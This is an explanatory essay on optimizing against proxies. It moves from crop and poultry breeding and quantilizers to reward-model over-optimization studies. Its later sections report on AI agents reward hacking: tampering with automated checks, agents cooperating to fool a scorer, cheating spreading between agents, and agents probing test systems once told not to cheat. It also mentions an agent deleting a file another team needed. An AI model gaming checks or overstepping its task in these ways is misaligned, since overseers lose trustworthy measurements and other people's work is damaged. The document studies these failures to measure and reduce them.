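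Protein content is also an imperfect proxy for nutritional value. Most of the extra protein in the high-protein strain is zein, which lacks lysine, an amino acid that people have to get from food. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* reports that the strain has relatively less lysine than normal maize. The protein figures would have misled a breeder who wanted more nutritious maize. There were also side effects outside the kernel. According to the University of Illinois College of ACES, people had noticed by the 1930s that the low-protein plants stay green longer than the high-protein ones.

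### Hens selected singly or in groups

Experiments with laying hens show how much the choice of proxy matters. Farmers usually keep several hens in a cage, and the hens may peck one another to death. A hen's egg production when she lives alone does not measure her effect on cage mates.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected the whole family based on how the group performed. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

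A later experiment compared these hens with two other lines from the same commercial stock. One was an unselected control. The other was a sample taken 20 years later, after the company had continued to select hens for their productivity in single cages. As Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) report in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, the commercial line laid the most eggs when each hen lived alone. In cages of 12, the group-selected line laid the most, and the differences in mortality were enormous:

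| Line | Mortality in 12-hen cages by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|
| Selected in groups | 20% |
| Unselected control | 54% |
| Selected in single cages | 89% |

These rates are higher than a commercial farm would see, because the researchers left the hens' beaks untrimmed and the lights bright so that pecking would show its full effect. The company may also have changed its line in other ways over 20 years. Still, the result fits the simple explanation that genes for laying more eggs can also make a hen more harmful to others. If so, selecting hens individually makes the flock worse from the first generation, even before any trait becomes extreme. Tests in shared cages could have revealed the problem early.

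Changing the housing can bring the proxy closer to the goal without changing the selection rule. Muir and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers selected quail for body weight in cages of 16. Weight responded to selection when the birds shared cages with relatives, but the response was indistinguishable from zero when the researchers assigned cages at random. A bird that harms its relatives lowers the weights of birds that carry many of the same genes, so those genes do less well.

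Breeders can measure again after each generation. They need to, because selection changes the genetic variances and correlations that a breeding plan relies on. An optimizer that makes one large jump has no intermediate measurements to reveal such changes.

### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a related distinction between two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try many options, score each and output the best, while a control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile adjusts its course as it flies but can't fly several routes and keep the one that hit the target.

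In its simplest form, Demski's "selection" is a filter that accepts or rejects existing options in a single round, as an employer does with applicants. Demski also includes natural selection and computer searches that build new options from earlier ones, which can produce options far beyond any in the starting population. The results about correlated tails apply directly only to the filter.

Optimization is difficult to measure in a control process. In a selection process, we can measure it by comparing the winner with a random option from the same pool. But a control process such as a guided missile takes only one path, so we have to decide which other paths it might have taken, and the measurement depends on that choice.

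Many systems combine the two. A chess program searches through possible moves, then plays one in a real game. Demski points out that such a search is only as good as its model of the world. The score inside the model is a proxy for the real result, so the optimizer's curse applies.

Demski is unsure how to distinguish selection from control. One possible criterion is whether every attempt matters or only the final output, but natural selection fits this badly, since it acts on living animals throughout. Demski also considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing the same system rather than two kinds of system, and admits to being "somewhat confused" about the issue.

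### Quantilizers

One response to these problems is to choose only from a familiar set of options. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a method in a 2016 paper. Its abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), imagines a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the system looks for the most profitable plan, it might well choose one that causes a crash.

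Taylor's quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans human traders would make. It ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, each plan in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and all other plans are ruled out. The expected amount of any harm the ranking doesn't account for is therefore at most 100 times what it was under the trusted distribution. If 1 human plan in a million would crash the market, the quantilizer causes a crash at most 1 time in 10,000, even if all such plans are in the top 1%.

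The table shows what the quantilizer gives up in return, for a normal proxy with a correlation of 0.5 with the goal.

| Fraction sampled | Average proxy (SD) | Average goal (SD) | Most that expected harm can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 10 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 100 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 1,000 |

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no option more than n times as likely. With n = 1,000, a 1-in-a-million disaster can become at most a 1-in-1,000 disaster. A limit on KL divergence alone is much weaker. An optimizer limited to the same 5.9 nats of KL divergence could raise the chance of that disaster to almost 48% by using the whole allowance to make this one outcome more likely.

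The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If 1 human plan in 50 did serious harm, a limit of 100 times that rate would exceed 100% and give no protection. *When to use quantilization* explains that the original theory assumes the overlooked part of the goal can only make things worse. The theory also needs some assurance that the trusted actions are reasonably safe. The post argues for this on the grounds that people who write a reward may forget some possible failures but ought not to forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

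A quantilizer is also of little use for problems that people can't already solve. If no human trader has a plan that beats the market, the top 1% of traders' plans won't beat it either. A smaller q helps only if good plans exist but are rare, and it weakens the guarantee. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to the idea, describes quantilizing as giving up some capability for greater safety.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. If a system makes ten decisions in a row and picks each from the top 10%, some sequences of decisions can become ten billion times as likely as they would be without selection. The Illinois breeders kept one ear in five, which is as mild as a quantilizer with q = 20%. But each generation's offspring became the population for the next round, and after 100 rounds the maize was unlike any in the starting population.

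## Optimizing AI systems against proxy rewards

Chatbot developers often use the same proxy both to select among existing answers and to create new ones. People can't judge every answer a language model writes during training, so developers ask them to compare a limited number of pairs of answers. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which is a proxy for the goal, the answer's real quality.

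Best-of-n uses these scores to select an answer and leaves the language model unchanged. With reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This can make answers common that the original model would almost never have written. To limit such changes, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

average score − β · KL

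Here KL is the KL divergence from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add to 1. If scores are normally distributed with an SD of 1, this shifts the distribution up by 1/β SD in the most efficient way. Halving β doubles the shift and quadruples the KL divergence.

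### The 2022 over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on the goal changes as this optimization gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

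The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the curve for best-of-n using up to 1,000 answers per question, then found that it still fit with up to 60,000.

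The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers, and the gain is gone at 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of that peak.

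Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger did not make over-optimization worse. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The bivariate normal model can't produce such a fall, because the most efficient shift would raise the goal linearly, by ρ · √2 · d. The a term in both curves has this form, and the b term measures the departure from it. Gao and colleagues link a to regressional Goodhart and attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length even beyond the point where it stops helping.

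They didn't test this explanation, and heavy-tailed error can also make the goal rise and then fall. But if the error is independent of the goal, the average goal can't fall below its starting level. Any method that gives more weight to higher-scoring answers is equivalent to a mixture of selections with different score cutoffs, and with independent error, none of these selections lowers the average goal. The fitted curves, however, eventually drop below the starting level and keep falling. If an optimized model gives worse answers than the original, either the errors depend on the goal or training has damaged the answers in some way unrelated to their scores.

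The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger systems.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested the reinforcement learning curve on methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimization.

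Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of updating the reward model with new human judgements during training, much as breeders measure again after each generation. If a and b stay the same, splitting the training into k equal stages adds b · d · ln k to the final gold score. This reduces the loss from the b term but leaves the a term unchanged.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

A KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to the behaviour on which its reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely if the reward model's error has a heavy tail, because some models then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score, an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and almost no improvement on the true goal.

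The construction uses a high cutoff t and makes scores above it more likely, but still rare. Suppose the original model's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. The new model scores above t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before.

| Cutoff t | Original chance of a higher score | New chance | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 14.9 |
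| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15.0 |

The average score rises by the same amount in nearly every row because the rarer answers have proportionally higher scores. Replacing the 10 with a larger number would raise the average further, and a high enough cutoff would again make the KL divergence negligible.

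The KL divergence is roughly the new chance of exceeding t times the logarithm of the factor by which that chance grew. The new chance is proportional to 1/t, and for this power law the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks as t increases. If the original chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and the KL divergence would settle at about 10 nats. For a normal distribution, the logarithm grows as t²/2, so a cutoff of 100 SD would require about 500 nats.

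The average value of the goal hardly changes, because the new model almost always gives the same kinds of answers as before. More precisely, if the goal has a light tail under the original model, its average can't move far when the KL divergence between the two models is small. This part of the result doesn't require the error to be independent of the goal.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the average goal without limit. To see why, suppose the goal and the error are both normal. The proxy is their sum, so the factor e^(proxy/β) is the product of e^(goal/β) and e^(error/β). Because the error is independent, the second factor changes the distribution of errors but not that of the goal. The goal therefore improves exactly as much as it would with an error-free reward model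 and the same β. However, the error adds to the KL divergence, so the language model has to change more to reach the same average goal.

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training will find them. In the table's second row, the extra reward comes from answers that the original model gives once in a billion attempts, which training would first have to find. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which might still improve performance on the goal. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence fixed, because a model could then raise its score by giving worse ordinary answers along with a few whose rewards are far too high.

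Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail but can create a new error. For example, a system that trades shares should treat very large gains and losses differently from moderate ones, but it would not if all rewards beyond the limits counted the same.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues then measured the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 answers from a language model. Starling's scores for the language model's answers were close to normally distributed. The shape of the distribution for random text was less clear, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

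Sampling can't reach the rarest scores, so the paper also reports a search for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best text found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. But the language model was so unlikely to write this text that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, for an average gain of only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its own figures.) The same KL divergence could raise the average of a normally distributed score by about 5 standard deviations, so this text is an inefficient way to gain reward.

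These results make the theorem's construction look unlikely for the two reward models, but they don't rule it out. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. More importantly, they don't indicate whether the errors depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence is the most likely reason Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

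### Best-of-n on answers with known correctness

When questions have a correct answer, researchers can check the goal directly. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ranks a language model's answers to each question by reward score and calculates the share that is correct at each percentile. If Q(u) is that share at percentile u, with u written as a fraction, the chance that best-of-n picks a correct answer is the average of Q(u) weighted by n · u^(n−1). At n = 64, nearly half of the weight is on the top 1% of answers. Best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if Q(u) falls somewhere as u rises.

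Errors that must eventually make the goal fall may not do so until n is large. Student t errors with ν = 30 must eventually bring the average goal back to its starting level, but Gui and colleagues saw no fall up to n = 512 in simulations. With ν between 2.5 and 6, the goal had clearly fallen by n = 512. They also show that normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than a random choice if the errors vary more among bad answers. In one simulation where best-of-n got worse, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

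They then examined public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, including mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each question had 32 answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. With the reward model Eurus, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32.

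Selecting with three other reward models made results worse from the start. Picking the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 points compared with picking one at random. This is apparently the same reward model whose scores had looked normally distributed. Such a drop can't happen if the errors are independent of the goal, whatever the shape of their tails, so Starling must have tended to overestimate incorrect programs the most.

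Gui and colleagues tried to predict which combinations across the whole dataset would benefit from a smaller n. The spread of the top scores did no better than guessing. A reward model's overall accuracy at ordering pairs of answers did almost as well as checking the top answers for correctness. In this dataset, then, a weak overall relationship between score and correctness was a good sign that a smaller n would help.

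Some good answers are too rare for best-of-n to find. If the original model writes a good answer only once in a million attempts, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. Theorists use the term "coverage" for the requirement that good answers be common enough. Drawing more answers improves coverage but also brings in rarer errors. Gui and colleagues describe several methods for managing this trade-off. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic selection rule that does not get worse with more samples. Khalaf and colleagues proposed ways to tune how strongly to optimize. A 2026 method called Best-of-Tails estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and selects more or less cautiously accordingly. It doesn't need correct answers to check against, but it might miss a problem like Starling's because it uses only the scores.

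Gui and colleagues instead propose checking a sample of top-scoring answers and limiting n where those answers are bad. In the six problem cases, this raised the share of correct programs by about 9 percentage points compared with always using n = 32. A softer selection rule did almost as well.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

If strong optimization depends mainly on the top answers, a reward model could be wrong about most answers and still be useful. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this by modeling the proxy as a fixed function of the goal. Two equally good answers always get the same score, so the proxy has no random error, though the function may have the wrong shape.

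Suppose a proxy ranks the bottom 90% of answers perfectly but puts the top 10% in reverse order. If we measure both the proxy and the goal as percentiles, their correlation is 0.998. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as the penalty weakens, the average answer first improves to about the 92nd or 93rd percentile of the original model's answers, then falls back to the 90th. A second proxy ranks the top 10% correctly but reverses the bottom 90%. Its correlation with the goal is −0.46, yet training on it with a weak enough penalty produces the very best answers.

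Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from the proxy reward's errors among the best answers. This follows from their model, but the model leaves out the ordinary scatter that causes regression to the mean, so it can't be used to estimate how much of a real shortfall comes from that scatter.

Their practical method uses a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each question. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. To improve the rubric, another language model compares two excellent answers and adds a criterion that separates them. In a medical example, the new criterion was whether the answer said urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

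A language model trained with the original medical rubrics gave better answers than a stronger model 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics using several varied pairs of excellent answers raised this win rate to 34.4%. On finance questions, the win rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. The model that wrote the original rubrics also judged these comparisons, as the gold model did in 2022, so the gain might be smaller with human judges. Scores on separate professional tests rose too.

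With longer training, the original rubrics led to an early peak followed by a rapid decline. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

The rubrics were less accurate for better answers. The original rubrics agreed with the judge on 66% of pairs of answers from a weak model but only 40% of pairs from a strong one, with ties counted as wrong. Refining the rubrics raised agreement on the strong model's pairs to between 48% and 49%. The gap looks like a relationship that breaks down among the best answers, but range restriction may explain part of it, since the strong model's answers probably differ less in quality than the weak model's.

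### Diminishing returns or exploitable errors

One view of these results is that the statistics of correlated variables mostly still apply. On this view, stronger optimization makes the goal fall further short of what the proxy score predicts, but still improves it. The 59 combinations without a problem at the top support this view, as do the mathematics tests that Gui and colleagues ran with 256 answers per question. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the results showed a clear decline.

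The opposing view is that a strong optimizer searches for errors, so their rarity in the original data offers little protection. The long training runs of Gao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues support this view, because performance on the goal eventually fell in both. The methods partly explain the difference in results. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats from the original model, while reinforcement learning can move a model much further. But KL divergence can't explain everything, since best-of-n with Starling failed on programs even though every candidate came from the original language model.

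AI agents, which carry out tasks such as programming on their own, are a harder test of the first view. The proxy is an automatic check on the finished work, and the goal is to do the task as intended. An agent can pass by tampering with the check, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

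Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent damages something outside its task, so the rates include more than successful attempts to fool a check. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

When an agent passes by tampering, the result no longer depends on whether it did the work, which is more than the ordinary divergence between proxy and goal. Passing can still be good evidence of honest work if cheating is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and every cheat passes. If it completes a task honestly half the time, fewer than 2% of its passes are cheats, but if it completes a task honestly only once in 1,000 runs, 89% are. Running the agent on the harder task until it passes would therefore usually select a cheat, even though it cheats at the same rate on both tasks.

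The tracker's averages don't show where a real task lies between these cases. But models given the same scenarios cheat at very different rates, so the relationship between proxy and goal depends on the model as well as the test. A correlation measured on one company's agents may not hold for another's.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the gap between proxy and goal by auditing 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. The model with the highest pass rate could therefore have been one that cheated well rather than the one that was best at solving the tasks.

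Measured rates also depend on how researchers look for cheating. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit of the same benchmark that found cheating in only 0.3% of logs. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls its own rates lower bounds because its automatic monitor can miss cases. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports those rates as 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also warns that more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect and do more harm. The harm could then grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program can automatically record when an agent uses one.

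### Why cheating doesn't behave like independent error

*Principled interpretability of reward hacking* found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less at chess and noughts and crosses when they had a workable honest option. If cheating were independent error, it would be equally common whether or not the models could do the task honestly. Errors like cheating are most common where the goal is hardest to achieve, and this kind of dependence can make strong selection harmful. The findings are preliminary and come from simple games.

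Agents also reason about how to fool a check. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents at OpenAI worked together to look for a general way to fool an automatic scorer. Gao and colleagues left such adversarial behaviour out of their account because their models were too weak for it.

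The errors of different agents are also not independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which teammates could see one another's work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated.

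The habit carried over to new problems. With no earlier work to look at, 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat did cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Answers from such a team are therefore not independent candidates, because one agent's discovery can give many others the same large error, much as a shared shock makes several variables extreme at once.

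Instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In the cybersecurity tests, a strict prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. Ordinary measurement error wouldn't move elsewhere in the test when researchers corrected one source of it. The shift fits the view that a capable agent looks for whatever errors it can still exploit. The large drop in cheating shows that developers and users can influence how often it does so.
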